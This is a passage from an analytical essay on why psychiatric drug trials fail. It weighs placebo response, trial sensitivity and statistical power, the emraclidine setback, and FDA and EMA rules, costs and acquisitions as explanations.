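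## The case that trials fail to detect drugs that work

Failed trials are the main evidence that companies have been choosing poor targets. But a trial can fail even when the drug works, if patients on placebo improve a lot or the ratings are too unreliable to show a difference. If that has happened often, companies have abandoned effective drugs, and some of the targets they gave up on are worth reconsidering.

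### What goes into the placebo response

*Why we need more research into the placebo response in psychiatry* (Huneke, van der Wee and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 30% of patients in antidepressant and antipsychotic trials respond to placebo. Only part of this response comes from the belief that a pill may help.

Some patients would have recovered anyway. Others only seem to improve, because of regression to the mean. Suppose a woman's MADRS score moves up and down around an average of 26, and a trial admits only people who score at least 28, so she can enter only in a bad week. If she scores 30 at entry and 26 six weeks later, the trial records a four-point improvement, although her illness has not changed.

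Entry thresholds also encourage raters to inflate scores. Laughren (2020), in *A Growing Crisis in Schizophrenia Drug Development*, notes that companies generally pay trial sites for each patient they enrol, with no reward for choosing suitable ones. This gives raters a reason to score borderline patients a few points too high. Once a patient is enrolled, the rater no longer has that reason, and the score drifts back down.

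Patients' expectations also affect how much they improve. In one study of social anxiety disorder, people who knew they were taking the antidepressant escitalopram improved about twice as much as those who took it believing it was an "active placebo". Huneke and colleagues also note that placebo responses are higher in trials with more drug groups, probably because patients know they are less likely to get the placebo. Attention matters as well, since trial staff see patients regularly and ask about their symptoms at length, which is more contact than many of them get in ordinary care.

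A group that received no treatment would show how much of the improvement on placebo comes from the placebo itself. A depression trial published in 2014 included such a group, but 40% of the untreated patients dropped out, compared with 10% on placebo and 25% on the antidepressant, which makes the comparison hard to trust. In *Placebo and nocebo effects of pharmacotherapy for obsessive–compulsive related disorders*, Hoffman, Williams and Stein (2026) checked many patient and trial characteristics across 15 trials in conditions such as compulsive hair-pulling, and found that none predicted how much patients improved on placebo.

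### How a drug's benefit gets lost

A large placebo response doesn't necessarily hide a drug's effect. If a drug adds five points to the improvement patients would have had on placebo, they will finish five points ahead of the placebo group, whether that group improves by 5 points or by 15. Trials of blood pressure drugs seem to work like this. *Does the rising placebo response impact antihypertensive clinical trial outcomes?* (Khan, Fahl Mar and colleagues, 2018) examined 63 trials of 23 such drugs, with about 32,000 patients. The placebo response rose between 1990 and 2016, but the response to the drugs rose with it, so the treatment effect held steady. Of 142 comparisons with placebo, 134 succeeded.

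Trials can understate a drug's effect when they include patients it can't help much. A patient who would have recovered on placebo has few symptoms left for a drug to remove, and a patient who doesn't have the illness can't benefit at all. Laughren doubts that all the patients in North American schizophrenia trials are acutely ill, because clinicians don't expect acutely ill people to improve as much on placebo as these patients do. Some people fake or exaggerate an illness to earn money from trials, and companies now use registries to catch them. Laughren thinks this is less likely in schizophrenia than in other conditions, but says nobody has looked carefully.

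If one in five participants cannot benefit from the drug, a true effect of 7 points in the others falls to an average of 5.6 across the trial, and the trial needs 56% more patients to detect it.

Unreliable ratings leave the average difference between the groups unchanged but spread individual scores more widely, which lowers the effect size. If random error accounts for 40% of the variance in scores instead of 10%, the trial needs 50% more patients. The risk grows with the number of sites because each has its own raters, who may interview patients and score symptoms differently.

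### Schizophrenia trials before and after 2009

The best evidence that trials have become less sensitive comes from the FDA, which receives the results of unpublished trials as well as published ones. *The Trend of Increasing Placebo Response and Decreasing Treatment Effect in Schizophrenia* (Gopalakrishnan, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared 32 trials submitted between 1991 and January 2009 with 14 submitted from then until 2015. All tested drugs against placebo in acute schizophrenia and lasted four to eight weeks. The table gives average improvements in PANSS points.

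| Trials | Placebo response | Drug response | Treatment effect | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before 2009 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 8.6 | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| All, after 2009 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 5.8 | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| North American, 1991–1998 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| North American, 1999–2008 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 6.0 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| North American, 2009–2015 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
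| Multiregional, before 2009 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Multiregional, after 2009 | 11.3 | 18.0 | 6.4 | 7 of 10 (70%) |

(The columns don't subtract exactly, because each figure is a separate average and two trials lacked some of the data.)

The decline was steepest in trials run only in the United States and Canada. Before 2009, their average placebo response was 4.3 points and their average treatment effect was 9.0. Afterwards, the placebo response was 8.5 and the treatment effect was 3.4. *Increasing psychopharmacology clinical trial success rates* misreports the fall from 9.0 to 3.4 as a decline in drug response. Patients on the drugs improved by about 13 points in both periods, but the difference between them and the placebo group shrank because the placebo response rose.

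Patients entered the later trials about as ill as before, with average PANSS scores between 85 and 100, so milder illness does not explain the change. But the later figures come from only three drug programmes, and only four of the trials were purely North American. One or two weak drugs could account for much of the change.

The steady drug response is also ambiguous. If the later drugs were as good as the earlier ones, and their benefit added to the placebo response, improvement on the drugs in North America should have risen by about four points as well, but it didn't rise at all. Either a high placebo response leaves less room for a drug to help, or the later drugs were weaker. The FDA's figures can't show which is true, because companies tested different drugs in the two periods.

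Dropouts also make the results harder to interpret. In the later North American trials, 55% of patients left early, compared with 33% in multiregional ones. The analysis used each patient's last available score as the final result, so it counted someone who left in the second week as barely improved. However, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found no clear link between a trial's dropout rate and its treatment effect.

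### The price of a smaller effect

A shrinking treatment effect makes trials much larger. Companies usually plan a trial so that a useless drug has a 5% chance of a statistically significant result and a working drug has an 80% chance. Under those conditions, a standard approximation is

patients per group = 16 / (effect size)².

The standard deviation in recent schizophrenia trials is about 20 PANSS points. At the pre-2009 treatment effect of 8.6 points, the effect size is 0.43, and a trial needs about 86 patients per group to detect it. At 5.8 points, the effect size is 0.29 and a trial needs about 190 per group. At the 3.4 points seen in the later North American trials, it would need more than 550.

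Companies enlarged their trials from an average of 90 patients per group to 117, but that was not nearly enough to make up for the smaller treatment effect. By the same arithmetic, 90 patients per group give about an 82% chance of detecting the older effect, while 117 give about a 60% chance of detecting the newer one. The actual success rates were 78% and 57%. The calculation is crude, since most trials tested more than one dose, but it suggests that the smaller effect is enough to explain why more trials failed.

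Larger trials may also make the problem worse. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a study of sixty years of antipsychotic trials, in which Leucht and colleagues argue that bigger trials need more sites and put more pressure on staff to recruit. As a result, patients become more varied, the placebo response rises and the effect size falls, so companies make the next trial even bigger. They recommend smaller trials with better-chosen patients, but don't detail how to choose them.

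### Emraclidine

Emraclidine, which strengthens the M4 muscarinic receptor's response to acetylcholine, shows how expensive this uncertainty can be. In a small early trial by Cerevel Therapeutics, patients with acute schizophrenia improved by 19.5 and 17.9 PANSS points on two dosing schedules of the drug and by 6.8 points on placebo. *Beyond dopamine* describes similar results from an earlier phase 2 trial of xanomeline-trospium, in which patients improved by 17.4 points on the drug and 5.9 on placebo.

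AbbVie bought Cerevel for $8.7 billion, knowing that the placebo response might rise in larger trials. According to Fierce Biotech's *AbbVie's $9B schizophrenia prospect flunks phase 2 trials, handing advantage to BMS*, it concluded that Cerevel had dealt with the risk. Cerevel had limited the number of countries and sites, had each patient's eligibility reviewed centrally, and trained and repeatedly certified its raters.

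In November 2024 AbbVie announced that both phase 2 trials, EMPOWER-1 and EMPOWER-2, had failed. Psychiatric Times' *Emraclidine for Schizophrenia Fails to Meet Primary Endpoints in Phase 2 EMPOWER* gives the average improvement after six weeks in each group of 122 to 128 patients:

| Trial | Placebo | Lower dose | 30 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPOWER-1 | 13.5 | 14.7 (10 mg) | 16.5 |
| EMPOWER-2 | 16.1 | 18.5 (15 mg) | 14.2 |

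The placebo response had roughly doubled since the early trial, while improvement on the drug was a little lower. AbbVie's shares fell 12% in a day, and the company later wrote down the drug's value by $3.5 billion. Analysts disagreed about why the trials failed. BioSpace's *AbbVie Shares Plummet 12% as Cerevel Schizophrenia Asset Fails Phase II Trials* reports that Stifel pointed to the very high placebo response, while BMO Capital Markets told investors not to blame it.

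The trial results partly support BMO's view. Trials of this size had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 points. In the pooled 30 mg groups from both trials, the benefit over placebo was about half a point, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 points worse to 4 points better. That is far below the 11 to 13 points in Cerevel's trial. Unless the high placebo response hid the drug's benefit, the drug was much weaker than it first appeared.

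AbbVie reanalyzed the data and found that the placebo response varied from site to site. According to BioSpace's *AbbVie revamps emraclidine expectations after mid stage schizophrenia failure*, the company reported "a clear efficacy signal" at the sites without a high placebo response, though it was more modest than in the early trial. Such an analysis can make an inert drug look effective. For example, if patients on a drug improve by 15 points at all ten sites of a trial, while by chance placebo patients improve by 20 points at five sites and by 10 at the other five, the drug does no better than placebo overall. Excluding the five sites with the high placebo response would make it appear to beat placebo by 5 points.

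Emraclidine's failure may also have a biological explanation. Xanomeline activates M1 receptors as well as M4, and the editor of Psychiatric Times suggested that the M1 activity may contribute to its benefit. AbbVie could not rule out a problem with the trials because neither included a group taking an established antipsychotic. If such a drug had beaten placebo and emraclidine had not, the problem would clearly have been emraclidine. The company planned to test emraclidine at higher doses and alongside existing antipsychotics. Ulotaront, a schizophrenia drug that researchers found with the help of AI, failed in 2023 in trials with a high placebo response, and it is also unclear whether the problem was the drug or the trials.

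### Designs meant to reduce the placebo response

Companies have tried for decades to exclude people who respond to placebo, because their improvement can obscure a drug's effect. In a placebo lead-in, every patient first takes placebo, often without knowing it. Investigators drop those who improve and randomly assign the rest to drug or placebo. *Increasing psychopharmacology clinical trial success rates* reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, found lead-ins ineffective. One likely reason is that people don't respond to placebo consistently. A lead-in works only if people who respond once will respond again, and Huneke and colleagues say it is still unclear whether they will. In the common single-blind version, the staff also know that everyone is on placebo during the lead-in, so they may treat and rate patients differently once the comparison between drug and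 placebo begins.

The sequential parallel comparison design builds the selection into the trial. Suppose investigators enrol 300 patients and give the drug to 100 and placebo to 200. After several weeks, 80 of the placebo patients have responded. The other 120 enter a second stage, in which half switch to the drug and half stay on placebo. This gives investigators a second comparison from the same patients, limited to those who did not respond to placebo. The final result combines the treatment effects from both stages.

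The design also has drawbacks. Patients who drop out during the first stage can't take part in the second, and the combined result comes from an unusual mixture of people, so it is harder to estimate how much the drug would help an ordinary patient. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that companies seldom used either design in trials they submitted to the FDA for approval, although the agency was working with them on sequential designs despite the difficulties.

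Other remedies change how patients are rated and selected. Some companies don't tell raters what score a patient needs to enter the trial, so that raters don't know which scores to inflate. Others pay outside experts to check each diagnosis or to interview patients independently. Laughren supports such efforts but concedes that there are only "soft data" on whether they help trials detect drugs that work. Methods that lower the placebo response often lower improvement on the drug too, which leaves the gap between the groups no wider.

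Huneke and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of making the placebo response predictable, even if it stays high. Companies might achieve this by standardising the trial features that affect it, such as length and the number of sites. They could then choose the right number of patients from the start.

### What 232 depression trials show

The data set for depression is much larger. Companies submitted 232 placebo-controlled antidepressant trials to the FDA between 1979 and 2016, with 73,388 participants. Researchers pooled the individual records and converted every score to the HAMD scale. Patients improved by 9.8 points on the drugs and 8.0 on placebo. After allowing for differences between trials, the treatment effect was 1.75 points, an effect size of about 0.24. The effect was larger in sicker patients, rising from 1.1 points in those who started at 16 to 2.5 points in those who started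 near 30.

An average of 1.75 could mean that nearly everyone gains a little or that a few people gain a lot. To find out which, the researchers looked at how individual improvements were distributed. Three overlapping bell curves fitted the data best. The curves were the same on drug and placebo, but the share of patients in each was different:

| Type of response | Average improvement (HAMD points) | Share on drug | Share on placebo |
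|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 16.0 | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| Non-specific | 8.9 | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Minimal | 1.7 | 12.2% | 21.5% |

Multiplying each average by its share and adding the results gives the 9.8 and 8.0 points. Nearly all of the drugs' advantage comes from the top row. About 15% of patients have a large response on a drug but would not have had one on placebo, so doctors need to treat about seven people to produce one extra large response.

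This estimate depends on the statistical model, because nobody can observe the same person on both drug and placebo in the same episode. The three curves don't show which patients belong to the 15%, and the researchers could not rule out functional unblinding, in which patients work out from a drug's side effects that they are taking it and improve partly for that reason. But if the estimate is roughly right, only a minority of participants in an antidepressant trial get a large benefit from the drug, and averaging their results with everyone else's dilutes it.

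### Has the placebo response kept rising?

People often blame failed antidepressant trials on a rising placebo response. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* summarises the review that popularised this idea, in which Walsh and colleagues looked at 75 trials. They found that the share of patients responding to placebo had grown by about 7% per decade, but so had the share responding to the drugs.

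Furukawa and colleagues later examined 252 trials and found instead that the placebo response rate rose until 1991 and then stayed between 35% and 40%. Huneke and colleagues link this plateau to how trials were run. Eight-week trials at many sites became standard during the 1990s, and the response rate levelled off once these features stopped changing.

Khan and colleagues reject the claim that the placebo response has plateaued. A response rate usually counts only patients whose score falls by at least half, so someone who improves by 45% counts the same as someone who doesn't improve at all. Furukawa and colleagues also grouped trials into five-year blocks, which makes a gradual trend harder to see. When Khan and colleagues used average score changes instead, the placebo response was still rising. *Raising Placebo Efficacy in Antidepressant Trials Across Decades Explained by Small-Study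 Effects* similarly found that average improvement rose slowly in trials from 1979 to 2014, while the response rate did not rise significantly.

Yet the pooled FDA records, which also use score changes, show no trend in the placebo response after adjustment for patients' age, sex and severity of illness. Part of the apparent rise may therefore reflect changes in who enrols. The evidence for a rise is stronger in other disorders. Hoffman and colleagues cite work on anxiety disorders that found a steady increase with no break in 1991.

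Khan and colleagues, who believe that the placebo response is still rising, find that the treatment effect in antidepressant trials has not shrunk, and the pooled FDA records show the same. A recent rise in the placebo response, if there was one, therefore can't explain why so few new antidepressants have succeeded, though the placebo response may have kept trials from detecting good antidepressants all along.

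### Weak drugs or weak trials

Critics of antidepressants conclude from the same numbers that the drugs simply don't do much. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* relies on an analysis by Irving Kirsch and colleagues of 38 trials that companies submitted to win approval for six popular antidepressants. Patients on placebo improved 82% as much as patients on the drugs, and only 43% of the trials favoured the drug. *Guidelines for the pharmacological acute treatment of major depression* notes that German treatment guidelines credited antidepressants with a response rate about 25 percentage points above placebo, while more recent analyses put the gap at about 10 points. The article rejects a rising placebo response as the reason, because that response has plateaued since 1991.

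In *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, Kirsch asks whether anyone would notice such a small difference. He compares HAMD scores with doctors' overall judgements of their patients. Doctors typically rate a patient whose score has fallen by 3 points as "no change". A fall of 7 points corresponds to "minimally improved" and a fall of 14 to "much improved". By this measure, a treatment effect of 1.75 points is too small for doctors to notice.

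But the yardstick measures change in one person, and 1.75 points is an average over thousands. If the three-curve model is right, that average combines a minority who gain a great deal with a majority who gain nothing from the drug itself. Kirsch's figures would then describe the typical patient correctly but not show the minority's large benefit.

The size of the trials could also explain the 43% success rate. Those 38 trials had about 180 patients each. If each group had 90 patients, a drug with an effect size of 0.24 would succeed in somewhat more than a third of the trials. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need about 280 patients per group, and only 19 of the 232 trials in the FDA's records had more than 600 participants in all. A trial of the usual size would often fail to detect the benefit of even an ordinary antidepressant that doctors already prescribe.

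A weak drug and an insensitive trial can produce the same result. The easiest way to tell them apart is to include a group that takes an established drug. Pfizer did this when it tested its CRF1 blocker and its PDE10A inhibitor. The established drugs worked, so a high placebo response is unlikely to explain why the new ones failed. If the established drugs had failed too, the trials could not have shown whether the new ones worked. Only 6 of the 14 later schizophrenia trials in the FDA's analysis included such a group.

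Comparing old and new trials of an established drug could also show whether trials have become less sensitive. Risperidone has not changed since the 1990s, so if its advantage over placebo has shrunk in similar patients, the trials must have changed. If the advantage has held steady, the newer drugs are probably weaker. Testing this properly requires individual patient records from many companies' trials. Laughren reports wide agreement that a shared database of these records would be the best way to find out why the placebo response has risen, but as of 2020 too few companies seemed willing to contribute data or pay for it.

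## The case that rules and money hold drugs back

A drug that works still has to satisfy a regulator and then earn back the cost of its trials. If either is too hard, companies will leave good drugs undeveloped, even with a better understanding of biology and more sensitive trials.

### What regulators ask for

Since 1962, American law has required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" trials that their drugs work. According to a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), such trials must separate the drug's effect from spontaneous change in the illness, the placebo effect and biased observation.

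All three problems are large in psychiatry, so companies nearly always test new psychiatric drugs against placebo. Becker and colleagues object that companies rarely test them against a drug that already works. Approval therefore shows that a drug beats placebo, and doctors may not learn for years whether it is better than what they already prescribe.

Regulators approve a drug for a stated use, which in psychiatry is usually a diagnosis. If a drug greatly helps one in seven people with depression, its benefit has to show up in the average for everyone in the trial, unless the company knows in advance who will respond. The FDA accepts narrower groups, as it did with esketamine and brexanolone, but broad labels are commercially attractive to companies. CHDR's *Psychiatric Drug Development Renaissance* (2026) lists that appeal among four obstacles to lasting innovation.

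The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also wants to know whether the benefit lasts. Its current rules for antidepressants are in the *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products in the treatment of depression* (2025). Premier Research's *Bringing drugs for depression to market* describes the 2023 draft of these rules, in which the EMA asked for at least one study showing that patients who respond stay well, and recommended a relapse-prevention trial. In such a trial, everyone first takes the drug. Investigators then randomly assign those who improve to continue or to switch to placebo, and compare how many in each group fall ill again.

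The draft also dropped the requirement to include a group on an established drug. That makes trials cheaper but failures harder to interpret.

Long-term safety testing adds more work. For drugs that people may take for years to treat illnesses that are not immediately fatal, international guidelines call for safety data on about 1,500 people, including at least 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year. Drugs that act on the brain may also need tests of their potential for misuse. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), applications for psychedelics must include an assessment of abuse potential and a proposed schedule, the legal category that determines how tightly the government controls a drug. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) makes the final decision on the schedule, and the company can't sell the drug until it does. Zuranolone, for example, was approved in August 2023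 but did not go on sale until December.

### Why cancer drugs have an easier route

Cancer companies have long won approvals with a single pivotal trial. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes a cancer drug developer who has not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. The psychiatric drugs the FDA approved between 2013 and 2024 averaged nearly three pivotal trials each.

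Cancer drug companies also make heavy use of accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992. It lets a company win early approval based on a surrogate endpoint and confirm the benefit later. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. In cancer, it is often tumour shrinkage. Psychiatry has no validated biological measure that could serve as a surrogate.

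Accelerated approval would save little time in most psychiatric trials anyway, because pivotal trials already last a median of six weeks and few surrogates could give a result much sooner. It could save more time in prevention trials. Becker and colleagues point out that regulators ask for a clinical benefit, but a person who is not yet ill has no symptoms to relieve. To show that a drug prevents schizophrenia, a company would have to follow people at risk for years.

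Psychiatric drugs can also use other fast routes to an FDA decision. Breakthrough designation, for drugs with promising early evidence in serious illnesses, brings more advice from the FDA and lets a company submit its application in parts. Priority review cuts the agency's target time for a decision from ten months to six. *FDA to consider ‘innovative approaches’ to psychedelic drug development* (Mezher, 2026) lists several psychedelics with breakthrough designation, including an MDMA treatment that received it in 2017 but was rejected by the FDA in 2024.

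### One pivotal trial instead of two

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that a single pivotal trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for approval. Congress had allowed this since 1997, and BioPharma Dive reports that many recent drugs had already reached the market that way. According to AJMC, the change will probably matter most for common diseases, since drugs for cancer and rare diseases already often needed only one trial. Psychiatry should therefore be among the fields that benefit most.

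Suppose 100 drugs reach their final trials and 10 of them work, a pessimistic assumption meant to represent drugs with new mechanisms. Each trial has a 60% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of making a useless one look effective. The 60% is about the figure calculated earlier for recent schizophrenia trials.

| Rule | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
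| One successful trial | 6.0 | 2.25 |
| Two successful trials out of two | 3.6 | 0.06 |

Requiring a second trial keeps out almost every useless drug, but it also blocks 2.4 of the 6 working drugs that passed the first. If only one trial were required, more than a quarter of the approved drugs would be useless. In practice the two rules differ less than this, because companies can repeat a failed trial and the FDA still wants confirmatory evidence alongside a single success.

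Under the FDA's June 2026 draft guidance, the single trial must be especially persuasive, according to Arnold & Porter. The usual statistical threshold may be too lenient when a drug seemed unlikely to work, and too strict when there was good reason to expect success. Confirmatory evidence can include trials of approved drugs in the same class, or knowledge of how the drug acts on the disease. Both are easier to supply for another dopamine blocker than for a drug with a new mechanism in a poorly understood illness, so the reform may help most with drugs similar to those psychiatry already has.

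Makary and Prasad predicted a surge in drug development. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, published by the consumer group Public Citizen, objects that they cited no evidence. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, former FDA officials told Al-Faruque (2026) that they were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The June draft also states a preference for clinical endpoints over surrogates, which gives psychiatry little reason to expect wider access to accelerated approval.

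### Faster reviews and stricter evidence for psychedelics

Makary had also tried to speed up the FDA's reviews. In June 2025 the agency began offering priority vouchers, which promised a decision within one to two months of a complete application instead of the usual 10 to 12. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness* (2026) describes an April 2026 executive order directing that vouchers go to suitable psychedelics with breakthrough designation. Days later, the FDA gave vouchers to two psilocybin programmes for depression and one for methylone in post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

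The programme did not last long enough to help them. Makary left in May, and the FDA has issued no vouchers since. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*, counts 22 vouchers and about a dozen approvals, several of them at least eight months faster than usual. In November, three days after Compass Pathways completed its application for psilocybin, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, though a government spokesperson said it was continuing. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) concludes that approval in 2027 is still possible but a decision by January is no longer assured. Even a working voucher would have cut less than a year from a process that averages 14 years.

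Meanwhile, the FDA asked for more evidence on psychedelics in its final guidance of July 2026, which replaced a 2023 draft. Patients usually know when they have taken a psychedelic, so functional unblinding is a serious risk. The agency suggests comparing the drug with a low dose of itself or with another psychoactive drug (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Psychedelics*). For chronic illnesses such as depression, it recommends measuring the effect at 12 weeks in a double-blind trial, then following patients for longer to see whether they relapse or need another dose.

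King & Spalding's *FDA's New Psychedelic Drug Guidance Paves a Path to Approval* (2026) describes a new FDA demand that results be "strongly persuasive". Investigators must also record euphoria and hallucinations as adverse events, even if patients enjoy them or they are part of how the drug works. These records may later support tight legal controls on the drug. The FDA may also weigh the risk of misuse by people who are not patients, so it could reject a drug that helps those who take it as prescribed.

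In September, senior FDA officials wrote that they were open to granting initial approval based on about 12 weeks of efficacy data and preliminary longer-term data. Companies could answer some questions about repeat doses after approval. Twelve weeks is still twice the median length of the earlier pivotal trials in psychiatry.

### Australia's quicker start

Reformers also want companies to begin testing in people sooner. In the United States, before a drug's first human trial, a company normally needs an ethics board's approval and must also submit an application to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews the science and safety of most early trials, and the company then only has to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial.

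In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo recommends a similar system for most American phase 1 trials of conventional drugs. She reports that Australian sites can start dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones, but that estimate comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. The FDA's formal review takes only a month, so any saving beyond that would have to come mainly from a shorter and simpler application.

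The FDA has instead chosen to simplify its own system. In June 2026 it clarified how much manufacturing data a first trial needs, because some companies had been submitting too much. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that this could save 6 to 12 months. The FDA also proposed a pilot in which companies prepare their applications with research institutions and submit them in stages. Wu's *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026) reports that the pilot formally began on 15 September, too recently to have produced useful results.

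### What a new drug costs and earns

The best evidence that cost alone can hold back a field comes from osteoporosis. Its main animal model, a rat with its ovaries removed, predicts results in patients so well that 84% of phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Companies have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are infrequent, so trials must be large and long. Teslo estimates that a typical phase 3 trial involves 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years, and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

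Psychiatric trials are far smaller. Those osteoporosis figures work out at roughly $50,000 to $60,000 a patient. At that rate, a schizophrenia trial with three groups of 117 patients, the recent average size, would cost about $20 million. If the treatment effect were only 3.4 PANSS points, as in the later North American trials, a two-group trial would need more than 1,100 patients and cost about $60 million. A full programme costs much more because it includes several trials and long-term safety studies. But much of the expense comes from weak treatment effects, which mean that more patients are needed to meet the same standard of proof.

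Slow development also uses up patent life. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before human trials begin. American law lets them extend the patent by half the time spent in those trials plus all the time the FDA takes to review the application. The extension can't exceed five years or leave more than 14 years of protection after approval. The table assumes that the company files two years before human trials and that the review takes one year.

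| Years from permission for human trials to application | Patent life at approval | Patent life with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 (median for recent psychiatric drugs) | 10.7 | 14 |
| 8 | 9 | 14 |
| 10 | 7 | 12 |
| 14 | 3 | 8 |

A psychiatric drug that takes the median time therefore gets the full 14 years. A drug loses protection only if its programme lasts longer than about eight years, and each year beyond that means one less year of sales without generic competition.

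Delay can still discourage investment by postponing income. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. Nobody has shown that investment in psychiatric drugs responds in the same way, and their pivotal trials are already short.

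Competition from old drugs is a more serious problem for companies. Several best-selling psychiatric drugs lost their patents in the late 2000s and 2010s. *The Evolving Landscape in Psychiatry* (Kanade, Sodankar and colleagues, 2025) describes how large companies moved money into cancer and other fields that looked less risky or more profitable. A generic antidepressant may cost a few dollars a month, and insurers often won't pay for a new drug until patients have tried one or more generics. The placebo-controlled trials that win approval don't show whether the new drug is worth the extra cost.

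Giving a drug in a clinic adds another expense. BioCentury's *Mapping the psychedelics frontier in depression* (2026) notes that esketamine, which patients take under supervision, has still become a blockbuster. Psychedelic sessions last longer, and nobody yet knows how often patients will need them. Parrish (2026), in *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*, expects pricing, insurance coverage and access to help decide which psilocybin drug wins.

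### Forty billion dollars of acquisitions

If poor returns had been the main obstacle, large companies should have stayed away until prices or rules improved. Instead, they returned before the main reforms of 2025 and 2026:

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Main drug | Stage | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Bristol Myers Squibb | Karuna | Xanomeline-trospium | Phase 3 trials positive | $14 billion |
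| December 2023 | AbbVie | Cerevel | Emraclidine | Phase 2 | $8.7 billion |
| January 2025 | Johnson & Johnson | Intra-Cellular | Lumateperone | On the market | $14.6 billion |
| July 2026 | Eli Lilly | AtaiBeckley | Mebufotenin, a psychedelic | In trials | $2.8 billion, up to $3.8 billion |

*Lilly to buy AtaiBeckley for $2.8B, further validating psychedelics* (Bell, 2026) calls the purchase the strongest sign yet that large companies may be embracing psychedelics. *Lilly enters psychedelic drug race with up to US$3.8 billion AtaiBeckley deal* (Reuters, 2026) gives a higher figure because it includes payments that depend on the progress of two drugs. Investors did not count on those payments. Lilly offered $6.75 a share in cash and up to $2.50 more later, and the shares closed that day at $7.15 (Osborne, *ATAI-dyed Lilly tees up in psychedelics, finds $3.8B fit*). Lilly completed the purchase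 in September (Eli Lilly, *Lilly completes acquisition of AtaiBeckley to advance therapies for treatment-resistant depression*, 2026).

Karuna is the clearest case against blaming rules and money. Its drug faced cheap generic antipsychotics and the old approval rules, yet Bristol Myers Squibb paid $14 billion for the company once trials showed that the drug worked. That fits what GSK said when it withdrew in 2010, that it was waiting for compelling new science. Intra-Cellular's price is even harder to reconcile with the claim that generics make psychiatry unprofitable, since its drug, lumateperone, acts on the same receptors as many cheaper drugs. AbbVie's purchase of Cerevel shows that companies were willing to pay billions on early evidence, which in that case later failed to hold up.

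These prices do not show that early research is well funded. Large companies bought drugs that smaller ones had already taken into trials, and a promising target that has no drug yet may still struggle to find a backer. Old drugs without patents may struggle too, because a company that pays for a trial can't stop others from selling the drug.

### What looser rules would let through

Defenders of the current standard of evidence argue that lowering it would put useless or harmful drugs on the market. Psychiatry's record supports them, since aprepitant and iclepertin each did well in an early trial and then failed in phase 3. If a regulator had approved these drugs on their early results, patients would have been exposed to side effects and insurers would have paid for drugs that didn't work. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official whom Kuntz cites, warned that the shortened voucher reviews put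 safety at risk and gave political appointees too much say.

Critics reply that delay harms patients too, and that an overly strict standard rejects drugs that work. Becker and colleagues instead argue for a stricter rule, under which trials would compare every new drug with the current standard of care. They think this would push companies to aim for greater efficacy rather than make another version of an old drug. Such trials would cost more, because the difference between two working drugs is usually smaller than the difference between a drug and placebo.

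In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose that regulators decide which requirements to keep by identifying the uncertainty each one resolves, and accept cheaper evidence where it would resolve the same uncertainty. Laboratory comparisons may make another efficacy trial unnecessary for near copies of existing biological drugs. But the two see no substitute for a clinical trial when a drug is aimed at a target that nobody has validated in people. Most new psychiatric mechanisms belong in that second group.

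### The same regulator, different results

Rules that apply to all of medicine can't by themselves explain why psychiatry did worse than other fields. Dermatology is a good comparison because most skin diseases, like most psychiatric ones, are chronic and seldom fatal, and doctors often judge them with rating scales. Yet dermatology has recently gained new drugs at more than twice psychiatry's rate. In psoriasis, researchers identified the immune signals that drive the disease, and drugs that block those signals clear the skin of many patients, while few patients given a placebo improve much. A company can show an effect that large in a small trial. By the earlier formula, a trial needs about 178 patients per group to detect an effect size of 0.3, but only about 44 to detect one of 0.6.

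The timing is stronger evidence against the rules. Doctors made the great discoveries of the 1950s before the 1962 law required proof of efficacy, and for decades afterwards psychiatry found almost nothing new. But statins and ACE inhibitors reached heart patients under the same law, so the requirement did not block drugs with new mechanisms where the biology was better understood.

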